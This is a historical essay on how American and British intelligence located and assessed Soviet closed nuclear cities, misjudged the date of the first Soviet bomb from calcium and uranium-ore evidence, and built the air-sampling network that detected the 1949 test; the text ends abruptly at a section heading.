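# How Western Intelligence Found and Assessed Soviet Closed Cities and Secret Weapons Facilities

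## What the Soviet Union hid and what outsiders needed to know

After the Second World War the Soviet Union secretly built a nuclear weapons industry, much of it in closed cities, which were fenced towns that appeared on no public map and that outsiders needed a permit to enter. From 1945 until the end of the Cold War, American and British intelligence services tried to find these cities and judge what they produced. The services had very few agents inside the country, so they relied mostly on indirect evidence: trade records, air samples, letters, interviews with Germans who had worked in the Soviet Union, and later photographs from balloons, aircraft and satellites. Washington and Moscow have since released many of the files, so historians can now compare many of the estimates with what the plants actually did.

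Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* lists ten closed cities in the nuclear weapons program. Others did different kinds of military work. In 2001, the Russian government acknowledged 42 closed cities in all, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Closed Cities* (2017).

Soviet planners put the nuclear cities in dense forest deep inside the country, partly to keep foreign spies away and partly to help the plants survive an atomic attack. The isolation also suited the men who ran the bomb program. Lavrenti Beria, Stalin's security chief, led it in its early years, and the security police guarded it and supplied its builders, many of them prisoners from the Gulag camps. Siddiqi (2021), in *Atomized urbanism*, argues that the closed cities took their physical isolation and evasive vocabulary from the camps.

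Sarov, where physicists designed the first Soviet bomb, shows how such a city was laid out. It grew from 1946 around a former monastery some 400 kilometres from Moscow. The outermost layer was the special regime zone, a belt of countryside where every resident needed a permit and a passport. Non-residents could not stay overnight, hunt or even pick mushrooms there. Inside this zone, a double fence enclosed 232 square kilometres, about a third larger than Washington, D.C. Much of the enclosed land was forest, but it also contained the workers' town and several isolated technical areas with the laboratories, plants and test grounds. Armed guards patrolled a further double or triple fence around each technical area. In 1947 Stalin signed a decree assigning 1,400 guards to Sarov alone.

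The regime zone could be very large. For the plutonium works at Ozersk, Beria proposed a zone 25 kilometres in radius that included 99 settlements. Kuznetsov, in *Istoriia atomnogo proekta*, a Russian history of the program in the Urals, puts the zone's population in early 1948 at 95,877. The authorities listed 2,939 of these people for removal to other districts. Nearly a fifth of the household heads and single people on that list were included because foreign troops had freed them from captivity during the war.

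The table follows Bukharin and lists the cities from oldest to youngest. Several of them made plutonium or highly enriched uranium, together called fissile material, whose supply limits how many nuclear weapons a state can build. CIA analysts generally named a site after a nearby town or village.

| Present name | Soviet name | CIA name | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarov | Arzamas-16 | Sarova | Weapons design; warhead assembly and dismantling |
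| Novouralsk | Sverdlovsk-44 | Verkh-Neivinsk | Highly enriched uranium |
| Ozersk | Chelyabinsk-65 (earlier Chelyabinsk-40) | Kyshtym | Plutonium; nuclear components |
| Lesnoy | Sverdlovsk-45 | Nizhnaya Tura | Highly enriched uranium until the late 1950s; then warhead assembly and dismantling |
| Seversk | Tomsk-7 | Tomsk | Plutonium; highly enriched uranium; nuclear components |
| Zheleznogorsk | Krasnoyarsk-26 | Dodonovo | Plutonium |
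| Trekhgorny | Zlatoust-36 | Yuryuzan | Warhead assembly and dismantling |
| Zarechny | Penza-19 | Penza | Warhead assembly and dismantling |
| Zelenogorsk | Krasnoyarsk-45 | Zaozerniy | Highly enriched uranium |
| Snezhinsk | Chelyabinsk-70 | Kasli | Weapons design |

### The rules of secrecy

A secret plant had several names at once, and they kept changing. Officials knew the Ozersk works as Plant 817. Suppliers knew it first as Base 10 and later as the South Urals Office of Glavgorstroy. Glavgorstroy was a cover name for the directorate that ran the nuclear program. For a time, the plant was Military Unit 04219 in ordinary letters. From 1951 it also had post boxes, numbered mailing addresses that replaced an enterprise's name and location. Kuznetsov counts fourteen post-box names in use at the plant in January 1958. Anyone who obtained invoices or workers' employment records could not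 easily tell whether two numbers referred to the same plant.

The cities' names were also meant to hide their locations. Mail for Ozersk first went through the nearby town of Kyshtym, which revealed roughly where the city was. In January 1948 the authorities switched to the name of the regional capital plus a number, Chelyabinsk-40. Sarov was first called Arzamas-60, but it lay 60 kilometres from the town of Arzamas, and officials changed the number to 16 for fear that someone would work out the location. When the director at Snezhinsk announced the city's new name at a youth meeting, some residents wrote it on envelopes to their relatives, and the post office returned every letter.

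Inside the plants, staff replaced technical words with harmless ones. Uranium-238 became "kremnil", plutonium became "ametil", and a chain reaction became "oxidation". Doctors recorded radiation sickness as a disorder of the nerves and blood vessels. This was an extreme form of a general Soviet practice. *The materiality of secrets* (Siddiqi, 2023) describes a 47-page manual from 1948 that required every enterprise in the economy to have a secrecy department. Censors worked from lists of forbidden subjects, and because the lists were also secret, cautious people assumed that the law forbade more than it did.

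People were harder to control than documents, especially the builders, because they left when the work was done. At least 15 Gulag camps supplied labour to nuclear sites, and Ozersk had over 20,000 prisoners in late 1947. The security police tried not to send anyone whose sentence would end within three years. After construction, the prisoners served out their terms at Vorkuta, in the Arctic, and on release they had to live in the far north or Central Asia. None could return to central Russia until 1955, when some got permission. Soldiers who had worked on the sites signed a promise to keep silent for 25 years.

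German and Austrian specialists raised a different problem, since most of them would eventually go home and talk. Soviet officials assigned them research away from the production plants. They also required a cooling-off period of unclassified work before release, so that the specialists' knowledge would be out of date. Bukharin puts this period at two years. The CIA, in *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program* (1957), found that it was somewhat longer in practice. Most of the scientists gathered at Sukhumi on the Black Sea in the autumn of 1952, lost all access to classified work, and began reaching Germany in March 1955. Even while they had access, they saw only part of the research, because Soviet teams working in parallel on the same problems received the Germans' results but seldom shared their own.

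The permanent residents lived under similar restrictions and were compensated with better food and housing than other Soviet citizens had. They promised not to reveal the route to the city or name nearby towns, rivers or lakes. Censors read their mail. At first they could leave only on business or in an emergency. By 1954 plant directors could approve holidays outside, though workers who spent their holidays in the city earned a bonus of half a month's pay. Day passes became available to everyone in 1957.

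The government banned all civilian and military flights over the Ozersk works. According to Bukharin, the first aircraft to cross the site in almost 15 years was the American U-2 high-altitude spy plane that a Soviet missile shot down on 1 May 1960.

People did not always follow the rules. Kuznetsov describes offices without safes or locks, staff who threw secret papers into rubbish bins, and a convict who worked for a long time in the secret section of one of the building projects. These lapses were of little use to a foreign intelligence service that had nobody there to exploit them.

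### Two routes to a bomb and the traces they leave

Code names and censorship could not hide the physical effects of the plants. In intelligence work, a signature is any effect of a secret activity that outsiders can observe, such as heat, power lines, radioactive debris, unusual purchases or the movement of people. A nuclear site's signatures depend on how it makes its fissile material.

Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, which can sustain the explosive chain reaction of a bomb. More than 99 percent is uranium-238, which cannot, but one route to a weapon is to turn some of it into plutonium. Workers load very pure uranium metal into a reactor, where uranium-238 atoms absorb neutrons and then change into plutonium. They then remove the fuel, wait for the most intense radioactivity to fade, dissolve the metal in acid and separate the plutonium chemically. A reactor of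 this type makes roughly one gram of plutonium for each megawatt of heat it gives off over a day. Running continuously at 100 megawatts, it would make about 36 kilograms a year, compared with the roughly six kilograms in the Nagasaki bomb.

Plutonium production reactors generate a lot of heat, which usually goes into water. A plutonium site therefore needs a river or lake, and it gives off warm water or steam. The chemical plant releases radioactive gases when it dissolves the reactor fuel. Earlier in the process, making pure uranium metal requires buying large quantities of special materials.

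Soviet designers took aerial observation into account from the start. Their first choice for the plutonium works was a remote site near the Ufa River. On 14 November 1945 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the program, wrote to Beria asking for a different one. He warned that water in the cooling towers would be at about 80 degrees Celsius and that the steam would reveal the plant, especially in winter. Beside Lake Kyzyltash the reactor could draw enough water to need no towers. To the objection that enemy airmen could navigate by the lake, Kurchatov replied that this part of the Urals had a great many lakes of much the same shape. The government approved the lake site on 1 December, almost four years before the first Soviet bomb. The new site eliminated the steam, but the reactor's heat still went into the lake.

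Soviet security officials reasoned in the same way. I. M. Tkachenko, the government's representative at Ozersk, insisted on banning holiday parades because a spy who counted the marchers could estimate the size of the workforce and, from that, the plant's capacity. Kuznetsov treats the ban as one of the excesses of the period, but the reasoning behind it was quite sound.

The other route to a weapon is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235 from 0.7 percent to around 90 percent. The two kinds of uranium are chemically the same, so a plant has to separate them by the tiny difference in their weight. In gaseous diffusion, pumps force a uranium gas through porous barriers. The molecules that contain uranium-235 are lighter and move about 0.4 percent faster, so slightly more of them get through. A plant has to repeat this step several thousand times, with pumps running day and night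 at every stage. *Mission to Birch Woods*, Lowenhaupt's memoir of choosing U-2 targets for the CIA, gives the power demand of the American diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, as about 2,000 megawatts, the output of two large modern nuclear reactors. Buildings large enough to hold thousands of stages, with their own power station and high-voltage lines, are very hard to disguise.

A gas centrifuge does the same job by spinning the gas in a rapidly rotating cylinder, so that the heavier molecules collect towards the wall. It uses a tenth of the electricity or less, and rows of centrifuges fit into ordinary-looking factory halls, so most of the signature an outside observer could detect disappears. Design institutes and warhead assembly plants are also hard to identify from outside because neither needs much power or water. The only visible evidence may be fences, bunkers and railway spurs.

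### What intelligence had to find out

In the United States, the CIA's Office of Scientific Intelligence did much of the analysis. AFOAT-1, an Air Force office later renamed AFTAC, ran the long-range detection of foreign nuclear activity from 1948, and the National Security Agency listened to Soviet radio traffic. The Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee brought the agencies together, and their agreed judgments went into National Intelligence Estimates. Britain's Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) handled agents, while a British Scientific and Technical Intelligence Branch in occupied Germany questioned people coming back from the East. The allies shared a good deal of intelligence. According to the National Security Archive, they set up a joint program in the late 1940s, DRAGON, to identify the German scientists in the Soviet project and learn when they would return.

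These bodies had to establish whether a suspected site existed, where it was, what it did and how much it made. Evidence that settled one of these questions often left the others open. Radioactive dust from a test proves that a state has made a bomb, and large purchases of a rare metal show that someone is producing uranium, but neither shows where the plant is.

Even after aircraft could fly over the Soviet Union, the CIA needed to know where to look, because the best U-2 photographs covered a strip only five miles wide. According to Lowenhaupt, the agency wanted flights over Siberia because it knew so little about the region, but it had little chance of photographing a plant without knowing quite precisely where it stood. Removing a place from official publications could itself attract attention. By 1952, every administrative centre in one area near Krasnoyarsk had disappeared from the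 list the Soviet government published each year, and American analysts noticed.

To learn what a site did, analysts looked for telltale features such as a reactor's water supply or the long halls and power lines of a diffusion plant. They could not simply compare Soviet plants with American ones, because Soviet engineers had designed much of their equipment from scratch.

Governments most wanted to know how much fissile material the Soviet Union had, because analysts needed that figure, together with data on warhead design, to estimate the number of Soviet weapons. It was also the hardest information to get from a human source. Mikhail Gladyshev, who ran the plutonium purification shop at Ozersk, recalled handing over boxes of plutonium paste without knowing how much was in them. Even when he later became the plant's chief engineer, he did not see the production plan, which existed in a single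 copy and was known only to the director. Outsiders had to calculate a plant's output from the power it drew, the time it had been running and the efficiency of its machinery. Power lines and cooling water gave some idea of the power drawn, but efficiency depended on equipment inside the buildings. By 1965 American intelligence had correctly identified every Soviet centre for making fissile material, but it still did not know that one of them was enriching uranium with centrifuges.

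## Calcium shipments, uranium estimates and the wrong date for the first bomb, 1945 to 1949

In the late 1940s Western intelligence had no photographs of the Soviet nuclear plants, so analysts tried to estimate the program's size from its supplies. Making uranium metal for a plutonium reactor requires uranium ore and a substance, such as metallic calcium, that removes oxygen or fluorine from the uranium. Analysts estimated the ore supply from geological surveys and learned about the calcium from informants at a German factory. The amount of calcium suggested a much larger program than the estimated ore supply could support. Analysts trusted the ore figures, and on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test, they still thought the first bomb would most probably come in mid-1953.

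### The calcium at Bitterfeld

In December 1946 a chemical engineer from the former I. G. Farben works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, volunteered a report in Berlin. The plant had just begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day, and trucks took it to Berlin every afternoon in boxes labelled for Zaporozhe, in Ukraine. The engineer wrongly believed that calcium served as a "slowing agent" in making atomic explosives, but the Americans who read his report knew it was used to make uranium metal. Lowenhaupt, in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, writes that his office, the intelligence section of the American bomb project, had studied the Auergesellschaft, a company near Berlin that did this during the war by reacting uranium oxide with calcium. The office also knew that the company's uranium expert, Nikolaus Riehl, had gone to the Soviet Union with his research team.

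The office asked its people in Europe how much calcium Bitterfeld would make, how pure it had to be, where it was going, and how much German industry normally used. By mid-January 1947 informants had confirmed the engineer's story and raised his figure. The Soviet authorities wanted 30 tons a month, so pure that the plant would need to distil it.

Calcium has ordinary uses, so analysts had to rule those out. During the war Bitterfeld had made about five tons a month of 95 percent pure calcium for radio tubes and some 20 tons a month of calcium alloys for railway bearings. Neither product needed distilled metal. In the United States only two firms made calcium, and they produced three to five tons a year for non-atomic purposes. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) gives this as total American production, but Lowenhaupt's figure excludes what one of the firms, Union Carbide, sold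 to the US Atomic Energy Commission. The Soviet order came to 360 tons a year, roughly a hundred times American non-atomic use.

The purity limits were even stronger evidence than the quantity. Some elements, especially boron, absorb the neutrons that sustain a chain reaction, and traces of them in the calcium end up in the uranium. The Soviet specification allowed less than one part per million of boron or cadmium. One of the Bitterfeld engineers sold samples of the calcium to US Army intelligence, and Frank Spedding, a uranium specialist at the Ames Laboratory in Iowa, analysed them. By late 1947 he had found that the distilled calcium met American standards for reactor work.

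It was harder to learn where the calcium went. Informants mentioned Zaporozhe, Leningrad, Magnitogorsk, Kiev and Dzerzhinsk, but Zaporozhe turned out to be receiving equipment from Bitterfeld's magnesium plant. A better lead came from Adolf Krebs, a German scientist whom Soviet officials had flown to Moscow for a job interview without his consent. They took him to Elektrostal, a steel town about 60 kilometres east of the city, where he met Riehl, who was producing uranium on an industrial scale with electric furnaces. Krebs turned down the job and, surprisingly, the officials let him go home to East Germany. He soon fled to the West because he feared reprisals.

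Analysts then searched their files for Elektrostal and found a British report of uranium ore going there from the Jáchymov mines in Czechoslovakia. Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* puts the shipments at one ten-ton freight car every ten days. A postmark on one of Riehl's letters also pointed to Elektrostal.

An American informant with access to the Bitterfeld records obtained the last piece of evidence, a bill of lading, which lists a shipment's contents and destination. It showed that three rail cars of calcium had left on 26 July 1947 for Post Box 3, Elektrostal. The address included the town because the railway had to know where to deliver the shipment. Both ore and calcium were arriving at Elektrostal by the carload, so the town had to contain a uranium factory as well as a research group.

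Meanwhile Eric Welsh, the MI6 officer who ran British atomic intelligence, had recruited his own agent at Bitterfeld. The agent supplied monthly box-by-box shipping lists, product analyses and new Soviet specifications. Lowenhaupt thought that by 1948 the British and Americans knew as much about the technical side of the operation as the Soviets did. They learned very little about what happened to the calcium after it crossed the Soviet border.

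In the spring of 1948 Welsh and an American colleague, Charles Campbell, also planned to have the agent spoil the uranium by secretly adding boron to the calcium. Routine tests at the factory might have caught ordinary boron, so they chose boron enriched in the isotope that absorbs neutrons, which would do the same damage in smaller amounts. The Atomic Energy Commission lent the material without paperwork. Then Bitterfeld stopped distilling calcium for about a year, and the agent, afraid of getting caught, refused to add as much boron as the plan required. After the Soviet test the material went back into storage in the United States.

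### From calcium to uranium

Analysts could convert the calcium into an estimate of uranium because the two metals react in fixed proportions. With uranium oxide the reaction is:

UO₂ + 2Ca → U + 2CaO

Two calcium atoms, which together weigh about 80 atomic mass units, free one uranium atom weighing about 238. Each ton of calcium can therefore yield almost three tons of uranium in theory, so 30 tons would yield about 89.

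A real factory gets less uranium than the theoretical yield, because operators add extra calcium so that no oxide is left over, and they lose some metal along the way. The analysts estimated that 30 tons of calcium would produce 60 tons of uranium. In theory, that much uranium requires only about 20 tons of calcium, so their figure implies an allowance of about ten more tons, or half as much again, for excess and losses. Spedding had advised that uranium fluoride gave much better metal than the oxide, but using fluoride would not change the calculation, because it also needs two calcium atoms for each uranium atom.

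Sixty tons a month is 720 tons a year. Analysts estimated that two reactors like those at Hanford, the American plutonium plant in Washington State, would need about 200 tons of uranium to start and about 500 tons a year after that. Two such reactors had a combined power of 500 megawatts. At one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, they could make about 180 kilograms a year, enough for about 30 Nagasaki-type bombs.

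This was an estimate of capacity. The Soviet authorities might have been stockpiling calcium or ordering more than they could use, but they had few other sources. Union Carbide's files contained a translation of a 1938 Soviet paper on how the country might start a calcium industry, and analysts concluded that the Soviet Union had not built one of any size before the war.

The ore estimate suggested a much smaller program. The United States controlled nearly all the ore containing 50 percent uranium or more, while the Soviet Union had to use ore that often contained only 1 or 2 percent. In 1947, American analysts calculated from prewar geological surveys that the Soviets had 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and another 2,200 tons of uranium in the ground. A factory making 60 tons of uranium metal a month would have used all of this in less than four years.

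The analysts set out both measures in a summary report of 1 June 1947. They wrote that the calcium appeared to show that the Soviets were building two plutonium reactors with a total power of 500 megawatts, but that the estimated ore supply could not support a project of that size. They concluded that the program was "not proceeding well" and had made only enough metal for a very small pilot reactor.

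They could have concluded instead that the American estimate of Soviet ore was probably too low, since Soviet planners knew how much ore they had and were ordering calcium on this scale. Lowenhaupt, who had worked on the problem, later wrote that this possibility had not occurred to anyone, and he called the attitude hubris.

The calcium and ore estimates still conflicted two years later, in mid-1949. Analysts credited the Soviets with 680 tons of distilled calcium, enough for 1,500 tons of uranium metal, but the ore estimate allowed for only 850 tons, or 1,320 at most. The analysts settled on two possibilities, a single 250-megawatt reactor or a reactor of a different type.

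They learned only in 1956 that the first production reactor had a power of 100 megawatts. Both measures had led them to expect a larger start. But more reactors soon followed, and by the mid-1950s their total power had reached perhaps 700 to 800 megawatts. The calcium shipments were therefore a good guide to the scale of Soviet plans and, if anything, led to an underestimate. The Bitterfeld designs for a calcium works in the Soviet Union had allowed for one part to be doubled later, and Lowenhaupt thought this was the clue his colleagues should have followed.

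### The forecasts and the few months' error

The main forecasts came from the Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE), the analytical branch of the CIA and its immediate predecessor, and from an interagency committee on nuclear intelligence. The table shows how the forecasts changed.

| Date of forecast | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | 1950 | Some time between 1950 and 1953 |
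| 1 June 1947 | January 1950 | None given |
| 15 December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but doubtful before 1953 |
| 6 July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| July 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The first forecast, which its drafters described as "educated guesswork", came before the Bitterfeld report. Analysts gathered a great deal of information over the next three years, but Steury observes that their forecasts became more precise and less accurate. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee did somewhat better in July 1948, when it predicted a bomb by January 1951. Some senior Americans did much worse. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, expected the Soviets to need 20 years, and President Truman thought they would never build one.

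The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, which the Americans called Joe-1, on 29 August 1949. American aircraft picked up the debris, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of the released documents, notes that three days before the announcement ORE had circulated a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

On 17 October the director of the CIA, Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, defended the forecast before the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear matters for Congress. He argued that the error was only "a few months" and that the test had not taken the agency by surprise. The committee's chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, responded by reading out the estimate of mid-1953. Senator Eugene Millikin called it a "very bad mis-estimate". Hillenkoetter had supporters, including Representative Chet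 Holifield, who said that nobody could order intelligence out of Russia the way they ordered groceries.

Hillenkoetter was measuring from the earliest date in the forecasts. The test came about ten months before mid-1950, so he could have found an error of about four months only by going back to the June 1947 report, which gave January 1950 as its earliest date. Against the most probable date, the error was almost four years. He had also told Truman himself how little weight to give the earlier date. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), which he signed, describes a bomb by mid-1950 as only "remotely possible". The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did not change its mind. Its *Security and Intelligence* (October 1951) describes the forecast as having "missed the mark by a wide margin".

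### Why the forecasts were wrong

On 29 September 1949, Willard Machle, the CIA's assistant director for scientific intelligence, complained to Hillenkoetter of an "almost total failure of conventional intelligence". He blamed uranium ore estimates that rested entirely on geological reasoning from prewar data. Those estimates were certainly too low. According to Steury, the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals by 1946, and Western analysts had no direct evidence of them.

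Most of the ore came from abroad, and prewar surveys of Soviet territory could reveal little about that supply. A State Department note that accompanied the July 1949 estimate, published by the National Security Archive, puts annual Soviet production at 570 to 850 tons of uranium oxide, with more than 80 percent coming from outside the Soviet Union, chiefly from Saxony and Czechoslovakia.

But a shortage of ore does not explain the wrong date, because a first bomb does not need much uranium. The ore supply limited how many bombs the Soviets could build far more than when they could build the first. Analysts assumed that each ton of uranium passing through a reactor would yield 200 to 400 grams of plutonium, so the six kilograms in the Nagasaki bomb would come from 15 to 30 tons. A reactor needs a larger load than that to run, but even the 200 tons for two Hanford reactors was less than half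 the stock that the June 1947 report credited to the Soviets.

In July 1948 the CIA raised its forecast of the Soviet stockpile because it had decided that Soviet uranium reserves were larger than it had thought. The new maximum for 1955 was 20 bombs if the first came in 1953, or 50 if it came in 1950. The agency still considered 1953 the most probable date for the first bomb. This fits the view that the earlier uranium estimates contributed to the wrong date indirectly, by giving analysts a reason to treat the calcium orders as a plan the Soviets could not carry out.

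Analysts based the date on the American timetable. The first American reactor started on 2 December 1942, and the first American bomb exploded on 16 July 1945, about 31 months later. The June 1947 report assumed that the Soviets had just reached the pilot-reactor stage and could at best match the American pace. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, the report's "absolute lower limit". Later estimates placed the pilot reactor in the middle or second half of 1947 and gave mid-1950 for the bomb.

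The dates of the first Soviet reactor and bomb suggest that American experience was a fairly good guide to Soviet progress, but that analysts applied it from the wrong starting point. The reactor began operating in Moscow on 25 December 1946, and the bomb exploded 32 months later. Had the analysts known about the reactor, the same method would have led them to predict a bomb in August 1949. Steury, however, argues that American experience was a poor guide because the Soviets had the benefit of espionage, published information, German help and the knowledge that a bomb was possible.

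The Bitterfeld files also held a clue that the Soviets had a working reactor. In November 1946 the Soviets sent the factory a set of purity limits worked out from theory, and in February 1947 they replaced these with more realistic ones. Lowenhaupt and his colleagues supposed that the new limits came from experiments with a small mock-up that could not sustain a chain reaction. Lowenhaupt later realised that they came from the working reactor.

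This explains the error in the earliest date, but to reach mid-1953, analysts also had to believe that the Soviets would take about three years longer than the Americans had. They believed this partly because they trusted export controls. The United States had restricted sales of vacuum pumps from April 1946, and when informants reported in 1947 that Bitterfeld was short of pumps and heat-resistant steel, the American command in Germany stopped all shipments of both to the Soviet zone. A March 1948 report assumed that Soviet plants lacked essential equipment, and Steury thinks this belief probably explains the shift towards 1953. Lowenhaupt was unsure whether the controls had slowed the program at all, but was certain they had pushed Soviet-bloc industry into making more of its own equipment. The CIA had also heard that the "highest Soviet authority" was seriously disturbed by the lack of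 progress in the summer of 1947, which would have made a long delay seem more likely.

Evidence about heavy water also misled the analysts. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs either heavy water or very pure graphite to slow down its neutrons. The State Department note of July 1949 refers to "definite proof" of a large Soviet heavy-water program and says there were no rumours about reactor-grade graphite. If the Soviets were using heavy water alone, they would not have enough of it to make fuel for a bomb before mid-1951. In fact they had chosen graphite. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, Kurchatov told Stalin in 1946 that graphite would be quicker.

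The analysts could have used the calcium to correct this mistake too. A graphite reactor tolerates far fewer impurities in its uranium than a heavy-water reactor does, and the Soviet specifications were strict enough for graphite. Lowenhaupt found it odd that nobody had drawn this conclusion. He supposed the Americans had missed it because they used equally pure uranium in both kinds of reactor and expected the Soviets to do the same. The assumption that the Soviets were using heavy water explains only a small part of the error in the predicted date. The analysts never ruled out graphite, and they kept mid-1950 as their earliest date for a bomb, partly because they had evidence that the Soviets had finished a chemical plant for extracting plutonium.

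Another explanation is that too few people were paying attention. By Steury's count, ORE wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted to the Soviet bomb. The office was busy with the Berlin blockade, the Italian elections and whether Stalin wanted war. Burr goes further and writes that ORE failed to consider the calcium evidence. That is hard to reconcile with the June 1947 report, which discusses the calcium at some length, or with Lowenhaupt's recollection that his colleagues put the shipment data into the 1948 and 1949 estimates as fast as they could compile it. The specialists used the calcium evidence but gave it less weight than the evidence on ore. Inattention better explains the paper of 20 September 1949, which repeated the old forecast while other officials were already analysing debris from the test.

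The Soviets also had more help than the analysts realised. The CIA later judged that the German scientists at Elektrostal had probably sped up uranium metal production by 6 to 12 months. Espionage on the American project mattered more, and Burr writes that it saved the Soviets a year or two. Without it, by that estimate, their first test would have come between August 1950 and August 1951. This is close to the British forecast but still about two years before mid-1953, so espionage cannot explain the whole error either.

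At the hearing in October 1949, Senator Edwin Johnson asked why the Soviets should have stumbled on the best way to build a bomb without outside help. Hillenkoetter replied that Soviet scientists were highly proficient. A few months later, the British arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb and passed its secrets to Moscow. Steury found that even after the arrest, the CIA concluded in its July 1950 estimate that the Soviets had gained nothing from spying on the American project.

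## Air sampling and the detection of the first Soviet test, 1947 to 1963

In the summer of 1949, the CIA was forecasting a Soviet atomic bomb for mid-1953, but American weather planes were already collecting dust over the North Pacific to detect a test. An atomic explosion near the ground vaporises the bomb and some of the soil beneath it. The hot cloud lifts this material several miles up, and the wind can carry it around the world. The Soviet Union could close off a test site and monitor mail, but it could not keep the dust inside its borders. From the dust, American scientists learned that the Soviets had tested a bomb and roughly how it worked, but very little about where they had made or exploded it.

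### Building the system

In September 1946 General Hoyt Vandenberg, who ran the small agency that became the CIA, wrote to the head of the American bomb project about detecting foreign tests. *The Detection of Joe 1* (Northrup and Rock, 1966), written by two men who worked on the program, describes what followed. By March 1947 Vandenberg was trying to set up a committee of specialists. The armed forces were doing nothing to watch for a Soviet test when Lewis Strauss, a former Wall Street banker who had just joined the Atomic Energy Commission, asked about their efforts in April.

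Strauss got the services to act on an idea that was not originally his. In June Admiral Hillenkoetter, Vandenberg's successor, estimated that a working system would take two years, and the Commission's chairman replied that this was too long. Strauss then went to James Forrestal, the Navy secretary, who at first refused to believe that nobody was keeping watch. According to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*, Strauss told him that the Commission would do the job if the services would not. It would then have to ask Congress for planes and pilots, and Congress would learn that nobody had been keeping watch. Forrestal took the matter to General Dwight Eisenhower, the Army chief of staff. On 16 September 1947 Eisenhower ordered the Army Air Forces, which became the independent US Air Force two days later, to detect atomic explosions anywhere in the world, but he gave them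 no money for it.

Many experts thought air sampling could not detect a Soviet test. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, believed that a bomb exploded high in the air would leave particles too few and too small to catch. In December 1947 a panel he chaired expressed "grave doubts" that suitable instruments existed. In March 1948 Frederick Henriques, chief scientist of Tracerlab, a small Boston company, calculated that the vaporised bomb would condense into particles large enough for a filter to hold.

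Tracerlab had discovered the secret program through an unusual purchase, much as American analysts had discovered the Soviet uranium factory. A Tracerlab engineer was repairing equipment at an Army laboratory when he heard that the Army was about to buy many radiation instruments for a classified purpose. The company's sales manager and Henriques hurried to the laboratory, worked out what the order was for, and offered to supply the staff. Tracerlab became the Air Force's main contractor for analysing debris.

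The Air Force tested its detection methods in April and May 1948 during Sandstone, a series of three American nuclear explosions at Eniwetok Atoll in the Pacific. The detection teams tried almost any method that might work. *To Catch a Bug* (Gordin, 2009) mentions two Army teams that used telescopes to look for the flash of the explosion reflected off the Moon. The table gives the results for the main methods.

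| Method | Greatest range at Sandstone | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake sensors | About 800 km | Could not tell an explosion from an earthquake |
| Radiation counters on the ground | About 1,000 km | Too little debris reached the ground farther away |
| Detectors for very low sound | 1,600 to 2,700 km | Scientists knew little about how sound travels in the upper air |
| Air filters on aircraft | About halfway round the world | The aircraft had to cross the cloud |

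The Soviet Union's eventual test site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, was several thousand kilometres from the nearest American bases. Northern Japan, for example, is about 4,900 kilometres away. Given these results, only the aircraft had much chance of detecting a test at the site.

The filters worked because they concentrated the debris. A B-29 carried a holder with two sheets of paper, and according to the U.S. Air Force's *Report of Operation Fitzwilliam, Volume II* (1948), about 450 cubic feet of air passed through each sheet every minute. In three hours a sheet would filter about 81,000 cubic feet (2,300 cubic metres) of air and trap about 85 percent of the bomb particles in that air. The summary volume, *Report of Operation Fitzwilliam Vol 1* (1948), estimates that such methods could detect debris about a thousand times less concentrated than a counter could detect by measuring radiation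 in the surrounding air. Chemists could also dissolve the paper and identify what was on it, which the Air Force considered the only way to prove that a bomb had caused the radioactivity.

The trials also produced false readings. Some papers were radioactive even though the wind could not have carried bomb debris to where the planes had flown. Most of these papers had been flown low over land, and technicians had counted them within about five hours. The Air Force concluded that they had probably picked up natural radioactivity, which comes from radon gas in the soil and mostly disappears within a few hours. Fission products, the radioactive atoms left when uranium or plutonium splits, include many that last for days or longer. A second count would have distinguished the two, but technicians had counted nearly all the papers only once.

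Sandstone did not settle Oppenheimer's objection, because all three bombs stood on steel towers about 200 feet high and their debris contained a great deal of iron. Gordin notes that critics thought the Soviets could evade the system by exploding a bomb at high altitude. But Soviet planners did not know the system existed, and they put their first bomb on a tower too.

### The budget fight and the false alarms

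In August 1948 AFOAT-1, the new Air Force office in charge of detection, asked for $30 million for a year of research and development. The request had to go through the Research and Development Board, which controlled military research spending. Oppenheimer chaired the board's atomic energy committee, which would pay only for debris sampling and for studies of how to tell an explosion from an earthquake. The committee thought listening for distant explosions was not worth more effort. The $30 million request was cut to $12 million and then to $6 million, and in the spring of 1949 the board appointed a panel to spend the summer studying the whole subject.

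AFOAT-1 meanwhile set up a temporary network. From April 1949, one plane a day flew from Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska to the North Pole and back, and another flew to Japan. No one had told the crews what the filters were for. Every three hours they had to depressurize the aircraft so that someone could change the filter paper, at temperatures that Gordin puts as low as −60 degrees Fahrenheit.

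A filter paper triggered an alert if its radioactivity exceeded a fixed number of counts per minute on a Geiger counter. The threshold was 100 until 1 August 1949, when AFOAT-1 lowered it to 50 on the basis of experience. The network had 111 alerts before the Soviet test, all of them false. Investigators attributed them to volcanoes, earthquakes and ordinary changes in the background. Some B-29s repeatedly seemed to detect radioactivity, until someone realised that they had flown close to the Sandstone explosions and were themselves contaminated. The false alarms took up only some laboratory time, and they gave Tracerlab practice.

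### Alert 112

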